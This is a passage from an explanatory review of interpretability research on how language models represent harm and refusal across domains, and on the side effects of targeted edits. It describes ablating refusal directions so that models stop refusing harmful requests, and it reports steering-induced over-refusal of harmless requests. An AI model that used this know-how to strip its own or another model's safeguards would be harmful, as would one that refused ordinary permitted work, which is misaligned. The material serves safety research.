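# Domain-specific safety mechanisms in language models and the side effects of targeted edits

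## What a targeted edit is and how shared mechanisms are detected

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to respond safely when a user talks about suicide, asks how to build a weapon or wants help breaking into a computer network. Each of these subjects is a *domain*, or harm category, of safety policy, although studies draw the boundaries between domains differently.

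Sometimes a developer wants to change a model's behaviour in just one domain, perhaps because it is too brusque with people in distress or gives too much detail about malware. A *targeted edit* is a change to the model meant to alter only one behaviour. A *side effect* is any change the edit causes in another behaviour, whether it strengthens or weakens that behaviour. How many side effects to expect depends on whether safe behaviour about self-harm, weapons and cybercrime rests on one internal mechanism, on several, or on a common core with domain-specific parts. Nobody can tell which from the model's answers.

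### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is an unreliable assistant. Developers then use *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, to teach the model to follow instructions and turn down requests that could do harm. Turning down a request is called a *refusal*, or an *over-refusal* if the request is harmless, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program.

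Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that base models already refuse to some extent. This suggests that fine-tuning amplifies something already present rather than creating refusal from scratch.

OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this works well for openly malicious requests but badly for biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may help an attacker. OpenAI's web version of the work gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who could be planning a holiday show or building an explosive. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced training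 that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits, which may be a partial one. Counting refusals therefore measures only part of what an edit can change.

### Activations, directions and latents

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes, using those weights, while it reads a particular text. For every word fragment the model maintains a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and each layer reads this list and adds something to it:

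$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \text{attention}^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at the input to layer $\ell$. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) processes each position separately. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested four models that are small by current standards, with 28 or 32 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers.

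A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a *direction* is a vector in that space which researchers associate with a concept or behaviour. The usual way to find one is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $S$ of harmless ones, record the residual stream at one layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

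$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p)$$

Suppose for simplicity that the residual stream held only two numbers. Two harmless prompts give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1). Two prompts about self-harm give (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 4). The self-harm direction is then (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3). Suppose the same procedure gives (3, 4) for weapons and (0, 5) for cyber.

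*Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two directions point the same way. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

All three toy directions have length 5. The cosine is (4×3 + 3×4)/25 = 0.96 between self-harm and weapons, 0.8 between weapons and cyber, and 0.6 between self-harm and cyber.

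A single direction may combine several concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network used to separate them. It converts a residual-stream vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a *latent* with its own direction, which the SAE adds to the rebuilt vector when the latent is active. Ideally, each latent responds to one recognisable thing, such as legal disclaimers, so researchers can check which latents two domains share.

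### Ways of changing a behaviour

*Steering* changes activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Its simplest form adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the residual stream, $x' = x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the direction instead. In the toy example, adding the self-harm direction to the average harmless prompt moves it from (1, 1) to (5, 4), the position of the average self-harm prompt. It also moves the prompt 4.8 units along the weapons direction and 3 units along the cyber direction.

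In *ablation*, researchers remove a direction, a latent or some of the weights and observe which behaviours degrade. They use it mainly for diagnosis, though a permanent removal is also an edit.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by further training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. It gives the least control over which parts of the model change, and training on a narrow set of bad examples can produce broad bad behaviour, known as *emergent misalignment*. *Unlearning* is further training to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. Developers usually add a *retain set* to the training data, which contains examples of what the model should keep doing.

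Limiting an edit's effect on some behaviours does not prevent it from harming others. Raj chose steering strengths so that accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and common sense would fall by no more than a set margin. When that margin was three percentage points, steering lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a separate set of school arithmetic problems, by about 10 points on average. That average is rough, since only 14 of the 56 conditions individually showed a clear drop, but language modelling also got worse.

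### The single refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of the idea that one mechanism serves every domain. The researchers used difference of means to find a direction that refusal depended on in each of 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion weights. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the direction was erased, and refused harmless ones when it was added. In an early demonstration, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that this would be unethical.

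The test used harmful requests from ten categories, including malware, fraud, physical harm and privacy, and a single intervention lowered refusals across the set. The natural interpretation was that refusal has a bottleneck, meaning that before refusing, the model represents the need to decline in the same place whatever the subject. If so, an edit to refusal at that point would affect every domain.

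Arditi and colleagues called the result an existence proof and noted that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. This matters because domains could share a representation of danger even if the model responds to danger differently in each.

Averaging can also hide differences between domains, because a direction computed from a mixture of harmful prompts will resemble every domain in the mixture. The average of the three toy directions is (2.33, 4), and its cosine is 0.92 with self-harm, 0.99 with weapons and 0.86 with cyber, even though the cosine between self-harm and cyber is only 0.6. Joad and colleagues similarly criticize the earlier work for folding diverse safety violations into a single class. They describe a reusable core of latents that many kinds of refusal share, plus others tied to particular domains or styles.

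### Three hypotheses and what they predict

A *cross-effect matrix* makes the disagreement concrete. Each row is an edited behaviour, each column is a measured behaviour, and each entry is the change in the measured behaviour after the edit. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) filled in such matrices for 67 behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. The matrix below covers three domains, and **all its numbers are invented**. Each entry is the percentage-point change in the share of harmful requests in the column's domain that a model handles safely, after an edit meant to raise that share in the row's domain.

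| Hypothesis | Edited domain | Self-harm | Weapons | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | Self-harm | +20 | +18 | +12 |
| | Weapons | +20 | +18 | +12 |
| | Cyber | +20 | +18 | +12 |
| Separate mechanisms | Self-harm | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| | Weapons | 0 | +18 | 0 |
| | Cyber | 0 | 0 | +12 |
| Shared core with domain-specific parts | Self-harm | +20 | +9 | +6 |
| | Weapons | +10 | +18 | +6 |
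| | Cyber | +10 | +9 | +12 |

If all three domains share one mechanism, an edit has the same effects whichever domain it targets, so the three rows are identical. The columns can still differ, and cyber gains least in this invented model because it had the least room to improve. If the mechanisms are separate, an edit affects only the domain it targets, so every off-diagonal entry is zero. If the domains share only a core, each one gains something from an edit aimed at another domain and more from an edit aimed at itself. The core accounts for half of every effect in this example, but the fraction could be anything in a real model.

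Noise would make real matrices harder to read, and so would differences between editing methods. In a model with a shared core, an edit that happened to act only on the core would produce three identical rows, while an edit that acted only on the domain-specific parts would produce a clean diagonal. The same model could therefore look unified or divided depending on the method, which is a reason to compare results from several methods. The matrix also needs a column for harmless requests, because an edit that makes a model decline nearly everything will raise all nine numbers without revealing anything about how the model handles harm. Entries can also be negative, which none of the hypotheses predicts in this simple form.

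### Similarity, overlap and transfer

Filling in such a matrix takes a great many model runs, and researchers often rely on cheaper evidence. The cheapest is similarity of representations: compute a direction for each domain and compare them by cosine. A more detailed check asks whether the same components are at work in both domains, where a component may be a latent, a group of weights or a *subcircuit*, meaning a small set of components that a behaviour causally depends on. The most direct evidence is causal transfer. Researchers intervene on one behaviour and measure another, as in the matrix. Raj writes the transfer from behaviour $i$ to behaviour $j$ as

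$$T_{i \to j} = B_j^{(i)} - B_j^{(0)}$$

where $B_j^{(i)}$ is the score on $j$ while steering $i$, and $B_j^{(0)}$ is the score on $j$ with no steering.

A high cosine similarity between two directions does not guarantee that the effect of steering along one will transfer to the other. In the toy example, the self-harm direction, (4, 3), and the weapons direction, (3, 4), have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Suppose that a later layer, which determines whether the model refuses, responds only to movement along (−0.6, 0.8). The weapons direction moves the activations 1.4 units that way and the self-harm direction moves them 0 units, so only steering along the weapons direction would change refusals. Cosine similarity does not reflect this difference because it weighs all parts of the vectors alike, while the effect on refusals depends on the part that later layers use.

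Raj tested whether the cosine similarity between two behaviours' directions predicts how steering one behaviour affects the other. The experiment covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Raj steered one behaviour and recorded the change in another for each of the 42 ordered pairs, at seven depths in each model, which gave 1,176 measurements. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.29. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the similarity and the effect, the correlation fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. Similarity therefore helps a little in predicting which way the second behaviour will move, but hardly at all in predicting how far.

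These figures should be read cautiously because most of the transfers were small, and noise in small effects lowers any correlation. Six of the seven behaviours are also unrelated to refusing harmful requests, so the experiment is better evidence about the method of inference than about self-harm, weapons or cyber. But Ong and colleagues tested other models and many more behaviours, and found that similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. They also point out a limit that no better measure of similarity can remove. The cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A, but steering A can raise B while steering B lowers A.

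Low similarity between two directions does not prove that they are independent. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that two refusal directions at right angles can still affect each other under ablation. They also found several directions that do act independently, which contradicts the view that a single direction controls refusal.

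A model may also carry information that it barely uses. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that different language models encoded reasoning problems in similar ways, yet causal tests of that shared encoding flipped only 5.5% of answers on average, even on problems that most of the models solved. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap. All three pairs of standard text-generating models had detectably similar representations, but transferring an activation state from one model to the other affected the generated text in only one pair. Both papers compare different models rather than domains within one model, so they support the general caution but leave the question about domains open.

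Overlapping components are somewhat better evidence, depending on how researchers establish the overlap. Finding the same latents active in two domains shows only that they are present, and they might track something incidental, such as an imperative tone. The case is much stronger if ablating them damages safe behaviour in both domains. A null result is hard to interpret because models can have backup components. Joad and colleagues cite work on refusal features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. They write that their own interventions test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, but do not establish that it mediates refusal.

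Tests of causal transfer need controls, because pushing a model's activations hard in any direction may disturb its behaviour. Raj therefore compared the learned directions with random ones of equal size, with directions computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, and with random directions tuned to disrupt unrelated text by the same amount. Across 109 steering settings, the learned directions shifted their target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the controls shifted it by almost nothing. Those scores came from two-way multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote free text, steering away from refusal lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4, but steering towards refusal failed to raise it, giving a score of 2.51. An entry in a cross-effect matrix can therefore depend on the question format as well as on the edit.

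## Recognising harm: what categories share and what is specific to each

A model can give a dangerous answer because it fails to detect that the request is dangerous, or because it detects the danger and answers anyway. The two failures look alike in the model's output but call for different edits. The domains might also share one step, detecting danger or refusing, but not the other.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

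In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models encode the two at different points in the prompt. A chat program adds a few markers after the user's text, and researchers had usually read a model's activations after those markers. Zhao and colleagues also read them at the last word fragment of the user's instruction. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, they then examined harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

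Zhao and colleagues found that the model's representations of harmful instructions it had accepted were close to those of other harmful instructions at the end of the instruction. After the markers that follow, they were close to those of accepted harmless instructions. Harmless instructions that the model had refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position therefore seems to encode a judgement about harm, and the later one a decision about whether to refuse.

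Zhao and colleagues computed a direction from each position. In Llama 2 the cosine between the two was only about 0.1, yet adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests. To find out whether the directions have different effects, they devised a test in which a judgement of harm and a refusal lead to opposite answers. They told the model that a user wants to do something, such as make a cake, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

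For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly" without steering and "No" with the refusal direction added. This would be strange if the refusal direction represented danger. A reader of the team's summary pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the direction might not fully represent refusal either. The researchers replied that it may work at a shallow level, by directly eliciting the words models use to refuse. The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction has a separate function, but it doesn't show exactly what the refusal direction represents.

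Models also seem to keep recognising harm after they have been changed to stop refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested this on 12 small models from four families, including versions whose refusal direction others had already removed. The study measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Harm directions fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts averaged 0.982, and the versions without a refusal direction scored within 0.003 of the ordinary chat models.

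Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied from one risk category to another, while refusal directions were more consistent. If that holds generally, an edit to refusal should affect more domains than an edit to harm recognition. They suggest this might be why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe content in one area can damage its safety in others, though they left the idea for future work.

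### Fifty-five harm directions that nearly coincide

Other evidence suggests that recognition itself is mostly shared. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 narrow topics, including employment scams, racial hate and weapons. A probe is a simple classifier that scores an activation vector $x$ by computing $w \cdot x + b$, so its weights $w$ form a direction. The researchers then asked how many dimensions the 55 directions really occupy. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the axes that account for as much of a set of vectors as possible, and looked for the smallest number of axes, $m$, that together reach a share $\tau$ of the total:

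$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_{55}^2} \geq \tau$$

Here $\sigma_k$ measures how much of the set lies along axis $k$. With $\tau$ at 0.95, one axis was enough in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B except the second-to-last. If the 55 directions were equally long, this would mean that their typical angle from a common line was about 13 degrees or less.

This is weaker evidence for a single mechanism than it appears. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Any general difference between the harmful prompts and Alpaca's, including style, would push all 55 directions the same way. Llorente-Saguer found such a difference between Alpaca and AdvBench, another popular set of harmful requests. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop, while Alpaca prompts rarely do. A classifier that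 used only the final punctuation mark separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before measuring anything else.

The accuracy of Shah and colleagues' probes also fell from 90% on held-out prompts of the same kind to 65% on prompts from other datasets, as one would expect if the probes had partly learned the style of the training sets.

Ablating all 55 of these directions did not make the model less safe. The share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts went from 89% to 91%, which suggests that the model does not recognise harm mainly through these directions. After the researchers had ablated a topic's direction, they could still train a new probe for that topic with an average accuracy of 87%, so the information remained available elsewhere in the activations. Steering along the shared axis did change behaviour, however. Shah and colleagues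 used it to nearly eliminate harmful responses in Llama 3.1. They also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 94% to 50%, although the same approach left the attack's success rate in Qwen2 at 100%. Steering along an axis can evidently change a behaviour even if the behaviour does not depend on that axis.

The small differences among the 55 directions did not follow the dataset's 11 broad topic categories. The researchers clustered the directions by similarity and compared the clusters with the categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The index averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. Ten prompts per topic may be too few to reveal the categories, or the categories, which people drew up for a safety policy, may not correspond to distinctions that the model makes.

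### What remains after subtracting general harm

Even if most of a harm direction is common to all categories, the part specific to each category could matter. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) isolated that part and tested what it does in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used the same 11 categories as Shah and colleagues but much better controls, pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that had a similar topic and sentence form. In one pair, both prompts ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, but the harmful prompt is about illegal cannabis and the harmless one is about heirloom tomatoes.

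There were 100 such pairs for each category, and a further 100 drawn from all of them. The researchers read the activations at the last word fragment of the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues had found the harmfulness signal. Difference of means then gave a vector $v_c$ for each category and a vector $v_g$ for general harm. The *category residual* is what is left of $v_c$ after subtracting the part that lies along $v_g$:

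$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g, \qquad \hat{v}_g = \frac{v_g}{\lVert v_g \rVert}$$

Suppose the residual stream held three numbers, with general harm at (3, 4, 0) and self-harm at (5, 5, 2). The calculation goes as follows:

1. General harm has length 5, so its unit vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0).
2. The self-harm vector extends 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 7 units along it.
3. The shared part is therefore 7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4.2, 5.6, 0).
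4. Subtracting this leaves the residual, (5, 5, 2) − (4.2, 5.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2).

The residual is at right angles to general harm, since 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 0. The cosine between self-harm and general harm in this example is 0.95, but the residual is still 30% as long as the self-harm vector. A category can therefore be highly similar to general harm and still have a substantial domain-specific part.

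Park and colleagues first repeated the "Certainly" or "No" test on about 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, adding one residual at a time. If a residual only represented the topic, the model should have kept answering "No". It often stopped doing so when the residual was for hate, harassment and violence or for adult content, and these two residuals had the largest effects in all three models. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller positive effects. The other five, including malware, fraud and economic harm, had little or no effect.

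In the second experiment, the researchers added the residuals while the model responded to ordinary harmless instructions, and counted how many answers became refusals. They compared the models by rank correlation, which is 1 if two models rank the 11 categories in the same order and around 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

| Effect of the residuals | Gemma and Llama | Gemma and Qwen | Llama and Qwen |
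|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests look harmful | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Harmless requests get refusals | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The models are thus closely similar in which categories have a harm signal of their own, but less similar in which of those signals lead to refusal. The adult-content residual induced the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. One plausible reason is that models learn about harm from broadly similar text, while each company trains refusal according to its own policy, but the experiment did not test this.

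In Qwen, a change that greatly affects recognition of harm can have little effect on refusal. The residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless requests that Qwen judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but only 1.0% of its answers became refusals. The illegal-activity residual raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points and induced refusals in 7.1% of cases. With about 100 prompts, that is roughly one refusal against seven, so the difference in refusals rests on a handful of answers and is much less secure than the difference in judgements. If a developer strengthened Qwen's recognition of hate in this way, a test that only counted refusals might show hardly any change.

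### How a domain-specific signal becomes a general one

The third experiment is the most relevant to side effects. Park and colleagues added a residual at one layer and measured how closely the activations at later layers aligned with the general harm direction. A residual has no component along that direction at the layer where they add it, because they have subtracted it, but most residuals still increased the alignment in later layers more than random directions did. The effect was usually largest for residuals added in the middle-to-later layers, and it grew with the amount added.

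This is possible because what a layer adds to the residual stream can point in a different direction from what it read. In the three-number example, a later layer might add half of the third number along general harm. Adding the self-harm residual, (0.8, −0.6, 2), would then move the activations 0 units along general harm at first, and 1 unit after the later layer.

This result suggests that subtracting everything self-harm shares with other domains is not enough to confine an edit to self-harm, because the model may turn the domain-specific part back into a general signal a few layers later. Of the three hypotheses, the result best supports a common core with domain-specific parts, and it suggests that those parts may feed into the core.

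Before adding the residuals, Park and colleagues rescaled them all to the same length within each layer, so small residuals were added as strongly as large ones. The experiments therefore show what effect a residual can have, but not how much it contributes when the model reads a real request about that subject. The general harm vector is also an estimate from 100 pairs. Any error in it would leave some general harm signal in the residuals, though this would not easily explain why five of them had almost no effect on harmfulness judgements.

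Park and colleagues' choice of prompts may also have led them to measure some refusal along with harmfulness. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered its partner, so harmfulness and refusal always occurred together in their data. They also identified refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", which could miss a cautious partial answer. But all three results held on a second set of 100 harmless prompts.

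### Where the taxonomy puts self-harm, weapons and cyber

None of the 11 categories corresponds neatly to self-harm, weapons or cyber. Park and colleagues took their categories from CatQA, a dataset that divides each into five subcategories, and sampled 20 prompt pairs from each subcategory.

| Domain | Where it appears in CatQA |
|---|---|
| Self-harm | One of five subcategories of physical harm |
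| Weapons | Weapon making under physical harm; weapons again under illegal activity |
| Cyber | Cybercrime under illegal activity; malware and viruses as a category of its own; phishing under fraud; data theft under privacy violation |

Self-harm therefore supplies only a fifth of the physical-harm vector. The rest comes from weapon making, assault, hazardous materials and unsafe practices. The modest effect of the physical-harm residual could hide a strong signal for self-harm and none for weapon making, or the opposite. A developer who wants to change how a model responds to people in distress needs to know which is true, and cannot tell from the category average.

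Cyber has the reverse problem, since its topics are spread across several categories. The malware residual had little or no effect on harmfulness judgements, which would suggest that a model recognises malware requests mainly through a general harm signal. The illegal-activity residual had some effect, but that category covers cybercrime along with drugs, weapons, theft and human trafficking. Whether cyber has its own harm signal therefore depends on which category is taken to represent it.

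Grouping prompts this way can also make the categories' vectors more similar. Physical harm and illegal activity both contain prompts about weapons, so their vectors would have something in common even in a model that handled every topic separately. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each subcategory its own probe, but this left only ten harmful prompts for each.

### Small studies that keep the domains apart

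One informal experiment compared five domains directly in Llama 2 7B. The experimenters wrote 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each domain, computed a refusal direction for each, and measured the cosine similarity between the directions.

| | Weapons | Cybercrime | Self-harm | Privacy | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Cybercrime | 0.63 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
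| Self-harm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Privacy | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Fraud | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1 |

Weapons and cybercrime form one group, while self-harm, privacy and fraud form another. The table shows only how similar the directions are, and the experimenters had not yet tested whether removing one affects refusals in the other four domains. If similarity does predict such effects, an edit aimed at weapons would be more likely to affect cybercrime than self-harm.

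Twenty prompts is a small sample for a vector with thousands of numbers. Sampling error makes two estimates of the very same direction point different ways, and their expected cosine is roughly

$$\frac{D^2}{D^2 + 2S/n}$$

where $D$ is the length of the true direction, $S$ is the total variance among prompts of one kind, and $n$ is the number of prompts of each kind. Suppose $S$ is ten times $D^2$, a ratio invented for illustration. Two people who each wrote 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts about the same subject would then get directions with a cosine of about 0.5. With 100 prompts of each kind the figure would be 0.83, and with 1,000 it would be 0.98.

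Noise on that scale is hard to reconcile with the cosine of 0.79 between self-harm and fraud, so the two groups are probably a real feature of these prompts. Their meaning is less clear, because self-harm and fraud have little in common as subjects. With so few handwritten prompts, the similarity may come from how the experimenters phrased them.

*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a larger study by Maruyama, Pace and colleagues, shows why phrasing is a serious possibility. It followed seven harm categories through 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, with 1,000 harmful prompts for each category. The category directions shared a general component but never merged. For example, violence and non-violent crime stayed close to general harm, while privacy remained well apart. With samples of this size, noise is unlikely to explain these differences.

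However, some of the same structure was already present before training, when the model's weights were random, so differences between categories could only reflect the words and sentence forms in the prompts. The structure changed considerably during early training and then stabilised, so wording may not explain all of its final form, but it is hard to say how much it does explain. The study also largely fails to separate the three domains, because it groups weapons with drugs and its seven categories include neither self-harm nor cyber.

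Tucker and Leon (2026), in *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models*, compared refusal directions across knowledge domains. Contrary to the informal experiment, they concluded that a single direction is universal, so removing it weakens safeguards in every domain. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because directions with a cosine of 0.35 still share a component. If refusal depends mainly on that component, removing it could affect every domain. Tucker and Leon's conclusion also concerns refusal, which Zhao and colleagues had found to be the more uniform of the two signals.

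Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, tested how four models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights represent social media posts about self-harm. They used two balanced datasets, of 400 and 600 posts. Their best probes reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.82 on the first and between 0.92 and 0.97 on the second, a gap they attribute to differences in the posts and their labels. In the first dataset, false alarms came mainly from mental-health advocacy, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis. Figurative language caused many of the misses.

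Unlike the requests in the other studies, many of these posts are first-person expressions of distress, and the writer may not be asking for anything dangerous. A model might use different signals to recognise them than to recognise a request for malware, even though a safety policy might list both as harm. The study cannot show whether this is so, because its comparison posts are not about weapons or cyber. The control posts in the first dataset contained no sensitive content, so the resulting direction may partly represent sensitive subjects in general.

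The study shows that a direction varies with the depth at which researchers measure it. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92 between self-harm directions in neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between directions in the first and last thirds of a model. The informal experiment on five domains used directions from whichever layers worked best, ranging from layer 10 to layer 12, so differences in depth could account for some of the separation in its results.

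Even within one layer, the harm direction depends on how researchers read the activations. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer computed one harm direction from the last token of the prompt and another from the highest value each activation reached anywhere in the prompt. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but they were about 73 degrees apart. That is slightly more than the 69 degrees between the weapons and self-harm directions in the informal experiment, even though Llorente-Saguer's two directions covered the same subject matter.

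## Refusing: eleven types of refusal compared

A model could detect harm in much the same way across domains and still have separate mechanisms for refusing. Joad and colleagues studied refusal in the chat models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They computed one direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, then counted refusals after adding or removing each direction. The prompts come from four public datasets, and some are requests that a model should decline for reasons unrelated to safety.

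| Dataset | Harm-related sets | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| SorryBench | Hate speech; crimes and torts; inappropriate topics; unqualified professional advice | |
| CoCoNot | Safety concerns | Incomplete requests; questions with no definite answer; tasks the model cannot do; questions that treat the model as human |
| WildGuardMix | Unsafe requests in general | |
| XSTest | Unsafe requests from a test of over-refusal | |

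These sets represent types of refusal rather than domains. When the researchers sorted the prompts by subject, every set covered many subjects, and the largest subject, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of the total.

### How similar the directions are

Joad and colleagues describe the typical cosine similarity between two directions as 0.4 to 0.6. That range hides a clear pattern in their figures for Gemma:

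| Directions compared | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-related with harm-related | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Other with other | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| Harm-related with other | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

The directions for refusing hate speech and crimes are the most similar, at 0.92. Much of the variation in the study is therefore between refusing harmful requests and declining requests that the model cannot fulfil. Self-harm, weapons and cyber would all belong to the harmful group, whose directions are more alike.

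Sampling error explains little of this. The researchers repeatedly drew 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts at random from a large pool, and the resulting directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with one computed from nearly 20,000 prompts. Dataset style is a more serious concern, as it was for Shah and colleagues' probes. SorryBench and CoCoNot have no suitable harmless prompts, so Joad and colleagues took harmless prompts from WildGuardMix. The CoCoNot safety direction has an average cosine of 0.64 with the four other CoCoNot directions, while the WildGuardMix direction averages only 0.24 with the same four. Since the CoCoNot safety direction and the WildGuardMix direction both represent unsafe requests, style probably accounts for some of the gap.

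### Adding a direction

To test the directions, the researchers chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests so that the unsteered model refused half of each. They then added each of the 11 directions in turn to steer the model strongly towards refusal. With every direction, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except with the direction for incomplete requests, which produced refusal rates of 65% and 70% in Llama and had essentially no effect in Qwen.

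The directions did change how the models refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for human-like questions replied that it was an AI and incapable of stealing. The direction for incomplete requests made it say it did not understand, and the crime direction made it call stealing wrong and urge the user to get help. In one reply, a model steered along the XSTest direction brought up sexually suggestive content and told the user to seek help if suicidal, though the prompt mentioned neither.

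The researchers also used a language model to classify 25 steered responses for each direction by the reason given for refusing. In Gemma, the directions for human-like questions and impossible tasks always led to refusals that cited the model's limitations, while safety was the most common reason for all seven harm-related directions. This pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for human-like questions most often led to refusals that cited safety.

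To check whether these differences came only from the topics, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the subject but invite another type of refusal. Rewriting unsafe requests as requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewrites had small effects in the expected direction, and two had none.

### Weaker steering and the limits of a pooled test

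If a model refuses nearly everything, there is little room for one direction to differ from another. The results for Gemma at lower strengths are more informative. This table gives the share of harmless requests that the model refused:

| Steering strength | Seven harm-related directions | Four other directions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21–29% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 56–82% | 38–40% |
| 60 | 96–100% | 47–71% |

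At a steering strength of 30, the choice of direction clearly matters, but some of the difference is only in potency. At strength 60, the four other directions produced about as many refusals, of both harmful and harmless requests, as most harm-related directions did at 30. This supports the researchers' comparison of steering to a single control knob, although some directions turn it further than others at the same strength.

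The baseline for the weak-steering figures was probably not the one described. If Gemma had refused half the harmless requests before steering, adding a refusal direction at strength 10 would have roughly halved its over-refusals. The corresponding results for Llama start from refusal rates of 44% and 26%, not 50% for both. Comparing the directions with one another is therefore safer than comparing them with the unsteered model.

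A more basic limitation is that the test pooled all subjects. Suppose half the requests were about weapons and half about cyber, and the model refused 50% of each. If one direction raised weapons refusals to 100% and left cyber alone, while another did the reverse, both would score 75%. At high strengths, the model refused almost every request, so a strong enough push along any of these directions must affect every domain. The pooled results don't show how far a moderate edit would spread.

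### Different mixtures of the same latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to investigate why such different directions have such similar effects. For each set and each latent $j$ they computed

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered})$$

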